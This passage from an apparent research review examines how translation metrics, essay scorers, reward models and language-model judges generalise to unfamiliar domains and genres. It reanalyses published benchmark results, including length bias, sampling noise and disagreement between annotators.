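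Comparing the two groups of pre-trained metrics avoids this problem, because all of them scored the same segments and were compared with the same human ratings, and noisier ratings would shrink a gap between the groups but not reverse it. The fine-tuned metrics were 0.10 ahead of BERTScore and PRISM on WMT but 0.03 behind them on the biomedical texts. Much of the reversal comes from one version of PRISM, which works without a reference and rose from 0.121 to 0.267. Without it, the fine-tuned metrics still go from 0.07 ahead on WMT to slightly behind on the biomedical texts.

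GEMBA prompts a general language model and isn't fine-tuned on ratings, yet it lost its whole lead on biomedical texts. Zouhar and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows what that model was trained on, so it may have been trained on WMT data. If it wasn't, something other than fine-tuning can also make a metric fail on biomedical texts.

In absolute terms, COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts. Its strongest version scored 0.284, against 0.267 for the best metric not trained on ratings, and it kept about two thirds of its lead over the surface metrics. BLEURT, another fine-tuned metric, dropped to 0.100, level with TER. The organisers' claim therefore holds for COMET only in the sense that it was still a good choice for biomedical text, but its advantage was smaller than at WMT.

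The biomedical set also covers only one new domain, because collecting more was too expensive. The mix of marked errors changed along with the texts. Accuracy errors, where the translation doesn't match the meaning of the source, made up 44% of the errors in the WMT set but 18% in the biomedical set. The systems may have made different mistakes, or the linguists may have marked them differently, but either way a metric that had learned the usual WMT mix was at a disadvantage.

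### Retraining COMET

COMET uses a language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into three lists of numbers. A small network learns to predict the human score from them. COMET is trained first on overall ratings from past WMT competitions, then on scores derived from marked errors.

To find where the weakness arises, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET on three language pairs, varying the amount of each training stage. With no training on ratings, τ was 0.118 on WMT and 0.071 on the biomedical texts. One pass through the overall WMT ratings raised it to 0.324 and 0.282, a gain of about 0.21 on both test sets. Some of that gain is expected because the top network starts with random values and has to learn to use the language model's output at all. But what it learned evidently also helped with biomedical text.

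The team found no sharp drop in COMET's performance on biomedical texts as they trained it on more WMT ratings, and concluded that the metric was weak there at every stage. That counts against the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that training a judge destroys its general abilities, since COMET doesn't seem to have been good at biomedical text to begin with.

Poor knowledge of medical language doesn't seem to be the cause either. Further training of the underlying language model on unrated biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Ratings from the new domain did help COMET: adding 1,000 biomedical judgements raised its τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, averaged over eight training runs. The first thousand brought over 60% of the total gain. Ignoring ties, the full set raised pairwise accuracy only from about 64% to 66%.

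Zouhar and colleagues conclude from this that nothing about biomedical text inherently prevents COMET from scoring it well. But COMET could also have learned those linguists' standards from the new ratings, since the test judgements came from the same annotation project.

Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues in the doctoral dissertation *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* that reference-free metrics are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on scarce, high-quality ratings. The biomedical results support this only weakly. The reference-free COMET of 2021 lost 0.089 between the two test sets, and its closest reference-based counterpart lost 0.079.

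### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 competition, a broader test that compared 48 metrics and prompted models across 16 language pairs. The organisers chose texts because they are hard to translate, including short stories and speech transcripts. Large language models did best at ranking whole translation systems. On individual segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three ranks, ahead of trained metrics that had done well in recent years. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore, and none of the three is trained on ratings. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis.

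This result resembles the biomedical finding on a larger scale, but it could also have several other explanations. All three winners use a human reference, whereas most of the main submissions did not. References can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 version of COMET also used them and didn't reach the top three. The competition also added new languages and longer texts. In 14 language pairs, annotators marked errors and then set a slider from 0 to 100, whereas the older ratings were collected differently.

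The choice of segments may have favoured chrF in particular. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. Prompted language models also did worse on segments than the three winners, so not being trained on WMT ratings is not enough to make a metric reliable on new material.

The next results are due from WMT (2026), which closed submissions on 2 August and holds its conference on 28 and 29 October. Entrants now mark errors as minor or major, and the organisers calculate a quality score by starting at 100 and subtracting 2.5 points for each minor error and 10 for each major one. The planned baselines include xCOMET, a fine-tuned relative of COMET, and current general models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Their scores could help show whether the 2025 ranking was specific to one test set.

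### TOEFL essays on eight new assignments

Each new assignment from a school or test company is unfamiliar material for an essay scorer. This is usually a smaller change than moving from news to medicine, since the type of essay and the grading guide can stay the same.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, as an essay scorer on unfamiliar topics. The model had been fine-tuned on 480 essays from the TOEFL English test that answered two assignments, one on whether cooperation matters more than it used to and one on choosing subjects out of interest or for a career. Gayed then ran it without changes on 12,100 TOEFL essays about eight other topics, written by speakers of 11 languages.

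The public collection gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores to bands. The model chose the same band as the human raters for 78% of essays (always answering "medium" would give 54%) and missed by two bands only twice. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.702 overall and between 0.677 and 0.730 on each assignment. The model did about as well on the six new topics that did not resemble its training topics (0.698) as on the two that did (0.716), so what it had learned evidently applied beyond essays about cooperation and careers.

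It is harder to say whether the new topics made the scorer less accurate. In earlier work, Gayed had trained the same kind of model on 120 of the 480 essays and reached a kappa of 0.828 on the other 360, but on a scale with half-point steps. Converting to three bands turns a half-point miss at a boundary into a full error, so the fall to 0.702 is weak evidence that the new topics hurt accuracy. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025), which Gayed cites, offers a better comparison because it used the same three bands. It trained two models on 3,192 essays from the collection with the eight topics and reached 0.81 on other essays from that collection, which suggests a loss of about 0.1. Some of that loss must come from Gayed's much smaller training set, so Gayed's conclusion that the scorer generalised with little measurable degradation may still be right.

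Average agreement also hid a difference between groups of writers. Within each band, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than those by speakers of East Asian languages. Gayed suggests that the model may respond to features of the writer's first language that the grading guide doesn't cover, or that the bands may be too coarse to show real differences in quality.

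Gayed's figures give some support to the second explanation. The 11 language groups fall in nearly the same order whether they are ranked by their share of high-band essays or by how generously the model scored them within bands (Spearman's ρ is about 0.96), and German speakers come first in both rankings. If a group writes better essays on average, its medium essays will tend to be nearer the top of the medium band, and an accurate scorer should rate them higher. But a scorer biased against weaker groups could produce the same order, and only the original human scores could show which is the case.

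### Leaving out one school assignment at a time

ASAP, a set of American school essays, is more varied. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (Hou, Ciuba and Li, 2025) describes ASAP's eight assignments as two argumentative tasks, four tasks based on a source text and two narratives. Each assignment has its own grading scheme.

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained essay scorers on seven assignments and tested them on the eighth, holding out each assignment in turn. They gave a language model the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate a trait such as content or organisation, without fine-tuning the model on the grades. They then recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of its attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text. For each head, they fitted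 a linear formula that predicts the grade from that head's activations. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so this gives 1,024 small scorers.

The best heads of Llama-2-7B reached an average kappa of 0.652 on the unseen assignments, and those of the newer Qwen3-8B 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system. But Chi and colleagues chose the best heads using the test essays, which favours their method, and they say the comparison doesn't show that it is better. The results do show that the models contain information from which a simple formula can predict grades on a new assignment. A developer with no grades for that assignment would still have to find the right head.

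The linear formula and the context given to the model both seem to have helped. Replacing the formula with a small neural network lowered average kappa from 0.652 to 0.587 for Llama-2 and from 0.654 to 0.554 for Qwen3-8B. The team infers that the model represents essay quality roughly linearly. The more flexible scorer may also have fitted peculiarities of the seven training assignments, as one would expect on the local-cue view. For Llama-2, kappa fell to 0.576 without the assignment text and to 0.541 without the instruction naming the trait. Gretz and colleagues had similarly found that BERT did better on unseen debate topics when given the topic's name.

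Every scorer trained on the other assignments had difficulty with assignment 7, one of the two narratives. The six earlier systems had kappas of 0.356 to 0.446 on it, and the best heads of the six language models had kappas of 0.456 to 0.570. The assignment can be scored, since BERT reached 0.715 when Hou and colleagues trained it on the assignment's own grades. The results aren't strictly comparable, because that figure is for the overall grade, while Chi and colleagues average over several traits. Still, a gap this large suggests that grades from the other assignments lacked some of the information needed to score this one.

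Chi and colleagues also tried leaving assignment 7 out of the training data. The average over all traits rose on four of the seven remaining assignments and fell slightly on the other three. The biggest gain was 5.8%, on assignment 8, which is odd because both assignments are narratives and one would expect grades for one to help with the other. That gain came mainly from the scores for content and for spelling and grammar, while agreement on the overall grade fell by 0.6%. Changes on the other assignments ranged from −0.8% to +2.4%, which may be noise because the team again picked the best head on the test essays. The result is weak evidence that adding an assignment doesn't always help.

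Prompted models also give uneven results. When Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of simple text statistics along with each essay, its kappa ranged from 0.251 on assignment 7 to 0.645 on assignment 6. With the same statistics, GPT-4 reached 0.345 on ELLIPSE, a separate collection of essays by English learners, while the smaller Mistral 7B reached 0.468.

In their review of essay-grading studies, Li and colleagues cite 0.70 as the level of agreement between automated and human scores that testing researchers prefer. Gayed's scorer exceeded it on four of eight assignments. Many of the reviewed results are below 0.70, but the review can't show how much of the variation is due to unfamiliar assignments. It covers only generative language models, not BERT-type scorers, and Li and colleagues gave up recording which models had been fine-tuned because the studies were often unclear about it. They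 also note that results tended to be higher on standard collections such as ASAP than on smaller sets of classroom essays. Agreement in a new course will probably be lower than the published figures.

### General standards or widely shared cues

In both fields, judges learn something from ratings that is useful on other material, so the results don't support the local-cue view in its strongest form. COMET's first pass through WMT ratings improved it as much on biomedical texts as on WMT texts, and a scorer trained on only two TOEFL topics worked on eight others.

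However, the scorers may be relying on a cue that works across many assignments, such as length, rather than on quality. Hou and colleagues chose statistics such as the number of words, characters and unique words because earlier work had found that each correlates with ASAP grades at 0.6 or more. A scorer that used one of these counts and adjusted its scale to match the graders' could reach a kappa of about 0.6, not far below the 0.65 of the best attention heads. Gayed's results include no length baseline for the TOEFL essays. The shared-trait view predicts good transfer between essay assignments, but a scorer that mostly rewards long essays with a large vocabulary would also transfer well.

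The translation results are more informative because they show how much the trained metrics improve on a simple cue, overlap with the reference translation. On biomedical texts, the metrics lost about two thirds of that improvement on average, and the best version of COMET lost about one third. The local-cue view predicts such a loss, but not how much it would vary between metrics.

Supporters of the shared-trait view could reply that the metrics weren't trained on enough kinds of text. Neither field has really tested this. The WMT ratings covered more than one genre, but none of these studies varied the number of genres while keeping the number of ratings fixed. A fairly simple test would be to train versions of COMET on the same number of ratings from one, two and four domains, then compare them on the biomedical texts with the version trained on 6,000 biomedical judgements.

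## Reward models and language-model judges across genres of writing

Most of the judges tested on arguments, essays and translations were small by current standards, and nearly all of them gave a score without first writing out their reasoning. Developers now build judges on much larger language models, and some of these judges write out their reasoning before scoring. Either change might help with unfamiliar text, because a larger model has been trained on more kinds of writing, and a judge that reasons could in principle work out what a good script needs instead of applying a rule it learned from chatbot answers.

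### Four early fine-tuned judges

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with four fine-tuned judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each fine-tuned judge had done about as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its developers' own test. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer at a time, and Auto-J can do both. The team also used LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. In its adversarial part, the incorrect answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent.

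| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Prometheus's test (r) | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82% | 68% | 0.40 | 62% | 31% |
| PandaLM | 66% | 69% | 0.42 | 59% | 27% |
| Auto-J | 78% | 72% | 0.61 | 70% | 28% |
| Prometheus | 54% | 45% | 0.86 | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 76% | 0.74 | 94% | 73% |

The last column averages four adversarial sets. On their own tests, the judges only roughly matched GPT-4, since PandaLM trailed it by seven points. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so those two measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

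How much the judges' accuracy fell on one another's tests depended mostly on the task format. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM nearly equalled it. The large drops came when a judge had to do a task its training had not covered, so they are weak evidence about the effect of genre. Prometheus was right on only 25% of JudgeLM's pairs when it had to choose directly between two answers, compared with the 54% in the table when it scored each answer separately.

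The adversarial results are better evidence for the local-cue view. A judge that scores 25% to 31%, well below chance, must be responding to something that favors the wrong answer. Given the test's design, that is most likely appearance.

Instructions also seemed to have little effect on Auto-J's judgments. When prompted to assess factual accuracy specifically, it classified 58% of question-answering items correctly, compared with 60% under its original general prompt. Huang and colleagues trained three judges of different designs on the same data, including one built on a relative of BERT. Measured by F1, where 100 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 83 to 85 against one another but only 64 to 65 against GPT-4. Judges trained on the same labels would tend to agree even if they had learned something general, so the adversarial results are stronger evidence for the team's claim that fine-tuning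 produces narrow classifiers.

### WritingPreferenceBench

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested newer judges on eight genres of writing. They had 20 language models write texts ranging from product manuals to poems, using prompts in English and Chinese. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3. The team kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

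The table averages the accuracy of each type of judge.

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models | 53% | 52% |
| Three generative reward models | 62% | 67% |
| The best of the three (RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B) | 73% | 82% |
| The other two | 56% | 60% |
| Fourteen prompted judges | 52% | 55% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality probably requires explicit reasoning, based on results of 52.7% for scalar models and 81.8% for generative ones. But the 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while the 81.8% is the best generative model's result in its better language. The six generative results average about 65%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to about 12.

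Much of that gap comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, without which the generative average is 58%. All three generative models come from the same series and write out reasoning, yet the two with 7 billion parameters differ by 25 points in English, twice the gap between the generative and scalar averages. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the best model's success. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, reached 62.6% in English, practically the same as the generative model with 14 billion parameters.

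The scalar average may also be too low. One of the four models, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English results are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out both models' English results raises the scalar average to 54.7%. At least one scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, can be distinguished from chance, although Ying and colleagues write that the group cannot. With 1,200 pairs, chance results should mostly fall within three points of 50%, and RM-Mistral-7B is well outside that range.

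The benchmark doesn't fully control for length either. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840 (the medians are closer, at 962 and 792). The paper reports no length baseline. As a rough estimate, if the two lengths in a pair were independent and roughly log-normal, always choosing the longer text would be right about 57% of the time, more often than the average scalar model. Length could therefore explain some of the best model's success, but it is unlikely to account for all of its 82% accuracy.

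The prompted judges had a different disadvantage because they were told to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance, whereas the annotators used separate criteria for each genre, such as completeness for functional documents and stage directions for scripts. Some of the judges' disagreement with the annotators may therefore come from this difference in criteria, as the perspectivist view would suggest.

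Models advertised for their reasoning had no clear advantage among the prompted judges. In English, Claude 4 Opus with extended thinking reached 61% and OpenAI's o3 reached 48%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 69% without extended thinking. The two best judges in English, Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote some of the texts. A bias toward their own style may have raised their scores, but Claude 4 also wrote some of the texts and scored lower.

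The evidence on whether larger models judge better is mixed. The generative model with 14 billion parameters scored 12 points higher than its smaller relative in Chinese and 6 points higher in English, but 11 and 19 points lower than the best 7-billion-parameter model. Ying and colleagues also write that the larger model was more stable across genres, with the standard deviation falling from 9.8 to 5.5, but this compares the smaller model in Chinese with the larger one in English. Within Chinese, the standard deviation rose from 9.8 to 13.2, and within English it fell from 7.2 to 5.5.

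### How much of the spread between genres is noise

AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Ying and colleagues call such swings catastrophic and see them as a sign that judges rely on superficial heuristics. Small samples could produce similar swings. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. The other genres' pair counts can be inferred the same way, and together the counts add up to exactly 600.

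| Chinese genre | Implied pairs | Pairs AceMath-7B got right | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 120 | 68 | 56.7% | 4.6 |
| Promotion and communication | 105 | 53 | 50.5% | 4.9 |
| Non-fiction | 47 | 26 | 55.3% | 7.3 |
| Fiction | 184 | 101 | 54.9% | 3.7 |
| Funny writing | 109 | 57 | 52.3% | 4.8 |
| Poetry | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 15.0 |
| Scripts | 11 | 6 | 54.6% | 15.0 |
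| Role-playing | 13 | 8 | 61.5% | 13.8 |

The standard errors are in percentage points and assume that the judge's true accuracy is 53.5% in every genre. The two most extreme of the eight results, poetry and role-playing, have overlapping 95% intervals of about 5% to 48% and 36% to 82%, respectively.

For a judge with the same true accuracy $p$ everywhere, the expected standard deviation across the eight genres is about

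$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8}\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of pairs in genre $g$. With the numbers above, this comes to 9.9 percentage points. The standard deviations that Ying and colleagues report for the four scalar models in Chinese average 10.0, and recalculating them from the genre scores gives 10.7. Sampling noise can therefore account for nearly all of the apparent instability in Chinese.

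Noise explains less of the variation between genres in English, where the smallest genres have 23 to 29 pairs and noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 7. The published standard deviations for the scalar models run from 7.3 to 12.4. Scripts are the clearest case of a real difference. Thirteen of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on English scripts, and the 14 averaged 32% on scripts but 65% on poems. Three of them got only 4 of 23 scripts right, and random guessing would do that badly about once in 800 attempts. All 14 judged the same 23 pairs, so their results aren't independent. But RM-Mistral-7B reached 78% on these scripts and the best generative model 86%, so the annotators' choices were evidently predictable. The prompted judges probably shared a preference in scripts that the annotators didn't have, or lacked the annotators' criteria.

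### Matching an answer to a request

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found nearly the opposite. The generative judges they tested did worse on writing than on reasoning, while most scalar reward models did slightly better on writing. They gave 24 judges prompts from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each of 1,097 original prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed in traits such as formality, length and technical detail. Zhou and Li then used other prompts to make each answer the right one in turn. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing court documents, and a chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers.

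This design removes the usual benefit of surface cues. For any two of the four answers, each should win under its own prompt, so a judge that always favours the longer answer is right once and wrong once, scoring exactly 50%. On WritingPreferenceBench, the same habit can raise a judge's score. The table shows average pairwise accuracy for several types of judge.

| Type of judge | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
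|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (7) | 68% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Prompted to rank all four answers (5) | 62% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| Probability of "yes" to whether an answer is good (2) | 71% | 63% | 64% | 70% |
| Prompted to give a score from 1 to 10 (5) | 51% | 36% | 42% | 54% |

The scalar average leaves out RM-Mistral-7B, which scored about 50% in every domain. The run was probably faulty, since the same model was the best scalar judge of English on WritingPreferenceBench.

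Zhou and Li conclude that generative judges are much less accurate on writing. This is mainly true of judges that give scores from 1 to 10, and ties probably explain a good part of the drop. These judges give whole numbers, and a tie counts as an error, so their average accuracy can fall well below 50%. The other two generative methods were only 1 and 4 points less accurate on writing than on reasoning. Every type of judge, including the scalar models, was less accurate on writing than on chat. Zhou and Li suggest that long answers distract generative judges, since the writing answers were nearly twice as long as the chat answers, but they don't test this by comparing answers of similar length.

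The two benchmarks conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The generative judges in RMGAP are general language models that were not trained on preferences, while the one that succeeded on WritingPreferenceBench was trained both on preferences and to reason before choosing. RMGAP also tests whether a judge's choices fit the particular request, whereas WritingPreferenceBench tests whether they match the annotators' standard of good writing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model tested in both benchmarks, reached 63% on RMGAP's writing prompts and 53% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench.

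The right answers in RMGAP also come from how it was built rather than from human ratings. Two language models checked each set of answers and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random fifth of the data. High accuracy on RMGAP might therefore mean only that a judge matches styles to requests the way other language models do.

Larger models did perform better when the scoring method was the same. When asked to rank answers to writing prompts, Qwen3-235B reached 66% and Qwen3-8B 52%. But the best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 68%, and Qwen3-8B reached 63% when Zhou and Li scored answers by its probability of "yes" instead. Larger models didn't give stable rankings either. When Zhou and Li reworded each request twice, the order of the four answers stayed the same across all three versions in 16% of cases for Qwen3-235B, compared with 58% for the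 best scalar model.

### From Reddit stories to machine-written ones

Neither benchmark tests the same judge on both the kind of text it was trained on and another kind. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The team trained judges on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. To make the votes more meaningful, they required the winner to have been online for less time than the loser and dropped pairs with similar vote counts. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer.

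The best judge, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes on 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, reached 73%. Generative judges trained to name the winner directly did about as well as the scalar model, but those trained to write an explanation before naming the winner reached only 72%. This counts against the idea that judging creative writing requires written reasoning. It doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in general, because the explanations came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes on only 70% of pairs. A judge trained to imitate those explanations may also learn their mistakes.

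Cleaner data helped more than extra data. Fein and colleagues trained small judges on two larger, less filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. These judges levelled off at 65% and 70%, respectively. The judge trained on the larger set strongly favoured longer stories, which would have raised its score on a test not balanced for length.

The team then tested the best judge on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt. In an online study, crowd workers chose the judge's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

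Fein and colleagues write that the judge generalises to fresh stories, but the result is weaker than it looks. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart if the scores mean much. With normally distributed scores, they lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average. If the judge's scores correlate at $r$ with one reader's opinion, the reader should prefer the judge's favourite with a probability of about

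$$\Phi\left(\frac{4.7\,r}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Leaving out votes for neither story, readers chose the favourite about 58% of the time, which implies an $r$ of only about 0.06. A correlation of 0.3 would have given about 85%. Individual readers are noisy, so the correlation with average opinion would be higher, perhaps 0.14 if the reliability of a single reader is 0.2. That is still far from what 78% agreement on Reddit stories would lead one to expect.

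The experiment can't show why the judge did so much worse, because the texts changed from human-written to machine-written stories and the readers also changed, from Reddit users to paid crowd workers. The stories for each prompt may also have been similar in quality, which would lower any judge's correlation with readers.

### A judge trained on edits by professional writers

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained their judges, called Writing Quality Reward Models, on edits instead of votes. The edits came from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had scored and improved. They trained on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, assuming that the edited version was better. Their best judge averaged 74.3% on a benchmark of five collections, including held-out paragraphs from LAMP.

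| Collection | Pairs | Writing Quality Reward Model | Pangram (AI detector) | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror, human against AI | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice, including human against AI | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP, AI drafts and expert edits | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic, human against human | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
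| LM Arena, AI against AI | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

The 99.8% result on Synthetic Mirror shows little about writing quality. Pangram, an AI-text detector, gets every pair right, which it could do only if the human text was always preferred. Like a length baseline, the detector shows how well a judge could score without assessing quality. Without Synthetic Mirror, the best judge's average falls to 68%.

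On Art or Artifice and Style Mimic, the trained judge did about as well as o3, which was given none of the LAMP edits. The trained judge's higher average comes from Synthetic Mirror and from LAMP, the domain it was trained on. On LM Arena, where crowd workers chose between chatbot answers, it performed at chance. No judge exceeded 60% on that collection, so noisy votes could partly explain the result. The crowd workers may also have cared more about accuracy or usefulness than prose.

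A test with professional writers was more encouraging. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked nine of them to rank drafts and edited versions of AI-written fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The judge agreed with them on 66% of pairs overall, and on 72% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point on its ten-point scale. Its agreement with individual writers rose from 55% when the scores were within half a point to 80% when they were more than three points apart. LAMP contains no marketing copy, so this suggests some transfer to a new genre. But like the training data, the texts were AI drafts and versions with the usual flaws edited out.

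The best trained judge was a scalar judge built on ModernBERT, which is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model the team also tried. Neither size nor reasoning explains its lead. The Llama judge averaged 58% when trained on pairs alone. Adding explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its training raised the average to 67% when the judge had to write its own explanation, and to 70% when the explanations served only as extra input.

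Skywork-8B-v0.2, a general reward model, averaged only 60.5% on the same benchmark, though it scores 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On Style Mimic it scored 34%, so it mostly chose the text that experts liked less. A developer who relied on the RewardBench result would greatly overestimate how well the model judges literary prose.

### Judges from 2026

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer prompted judges on *LongJudgeBench*, a collection of long texts with expert judgments. The collection includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Chen, Dong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, for 526 comparisons, and averaged the results.

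| Judge | Simple prompt | With a scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% |

Each result has a 95% interval of about four to six points either way, depending on how often the judge picks the same text in both orders. Most differences between neighbouring judges are therefore too small to interpret, but the gap between Qwen3-32B with thinking and GPT-5.2 on the simple prompt is probably real. Thinking, in which the model reasons before answering, raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by two or three points, which could be chance. None of these judges came close to the best generative reward model's 82%, although that result covers only English and uses the full set of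 pairs. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

A scoring guide helped judges much more with research reports than with creative writing, where it hardly helped any judge except GPT-5.2. On 200 Chinese-language reports, a guide raised accuracy from 47% to 71% for GPT-5.2 and from 56% to 70% for Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off. One explanation is that a guide can list what a report should cover, but a judge still has to decide whether a story is original.

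Even a strong judge of reports can do badly on another kind of long text. With the guide, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1 both scored 71% on the research reports. When Chen and colleagues had both models rank scientific surveys by the quality of their content, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 20% of comparisons and GLM-5.1 on 65%. The surveys cover only 41 topics, but a 45-point gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain. A predicted tie counts as an error if the experts had a preference, so GPT-5.2's low score may reflect many predicted ties.

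Prompted judges also have trouble recognizing "slop", a term many readers use for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from an AI system. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors label news articles and answers to web searches as slop or not. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini then labeled the same texts using the annotators' full guide. Their agreement with the human labels was about zero, with kappas from −0.01 to 0.03.

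The models labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the annotators labeled 34%. This gap limits how high kappa can go. GPT-5 flagged 8%, so its kappa could have reached only about 0.29 even if the annotators had agreed with every flag. They agreed with just 38% of its flags, hardly more than the 34% expected from flagging texts at random.

Shaib and colleagues did somewhat better with a much simpler method, a linear classifier trained on features of sentence structure such as the depth of the grammatical tree and the number of noun phrases. Given one text labelled slop and one labelled acceptable, it gave the first a higher slop score about 68% of the time, with an uncertainty of nine percentage points. The labels leave little room to improve on this modest result, because the copy-editors who assigned them hardly agreed about which texts were slop (see "Annotators who disagree about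 quality").

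## Annotators who disagree about quality

The three copy-editors who labelled texts as slop or acceptable each had 15 to 30 years of experience, but they hardly agreed even after three rounds of discussion to align their labelling. Averaging more votes will remove such disagreements if they come from carelessness. But if readers apply different standards, a judge trained on one panel's average will be wrong for another panel even on familiar texts, and some apparent failures to transfer between genres are really due to a change in the readers or in the question they were asked.

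### Experts and crowd workers on the same texts

Linguists and crowd workers both rated 1,138 of the texts in GAQCorpus, using the same guidelines. Lauscher and colleagues averaged each group's ratings and calculated Krippendorff's α between the two averages.

| | Q&A posts | Reviews | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cogency | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Effectiveness | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
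| Reasonableness | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Number of texts | 500 | 100 | 538 |

They conclude that the difficulty of the task depends heavily on the domain. But debate posts weren't especially hard for the linguists. In pilot studies by Ng and colleagues, the linguists' agreement with one another on overall quality was 0.29 for Q&A posts, 0.33 for debates and 0.34 for reviews. The problem with debates seems to be that the two groups disagree with each other.

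Noisy ratings explain only part of the disagreement between experts and crowd workers. Romberg and colleagues calculated the agreement among individual raters on 538 GAQCorpus texts, which matches the number of debate posts. For overall quality, α was 0.25 among experts and 0.17 among crowd workers. If these values are the reliability of a single rating, and both groups had the same true scores, their averages should correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on whether one or three experts rated each post. The actual α between the groups was 0.19, well below that range. However, α also falls when one group is consistently stricter than the other, so the groups may have ranked the posts more similarly than 0.19 suggests.

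Practice may also have played a part, because the annotators rated debates first, then Q&A posts, then reviews, and so had the least experience with the guidelines when they started on debates. Whatever the cause, the judges trained on GAQCorpus also did worst on debates and best on Q&A posts. Three domains are too few to establish a link between annotator disagreement and judge performance, but a judge has little chance of matching a score that averages two groups with such different opinions.

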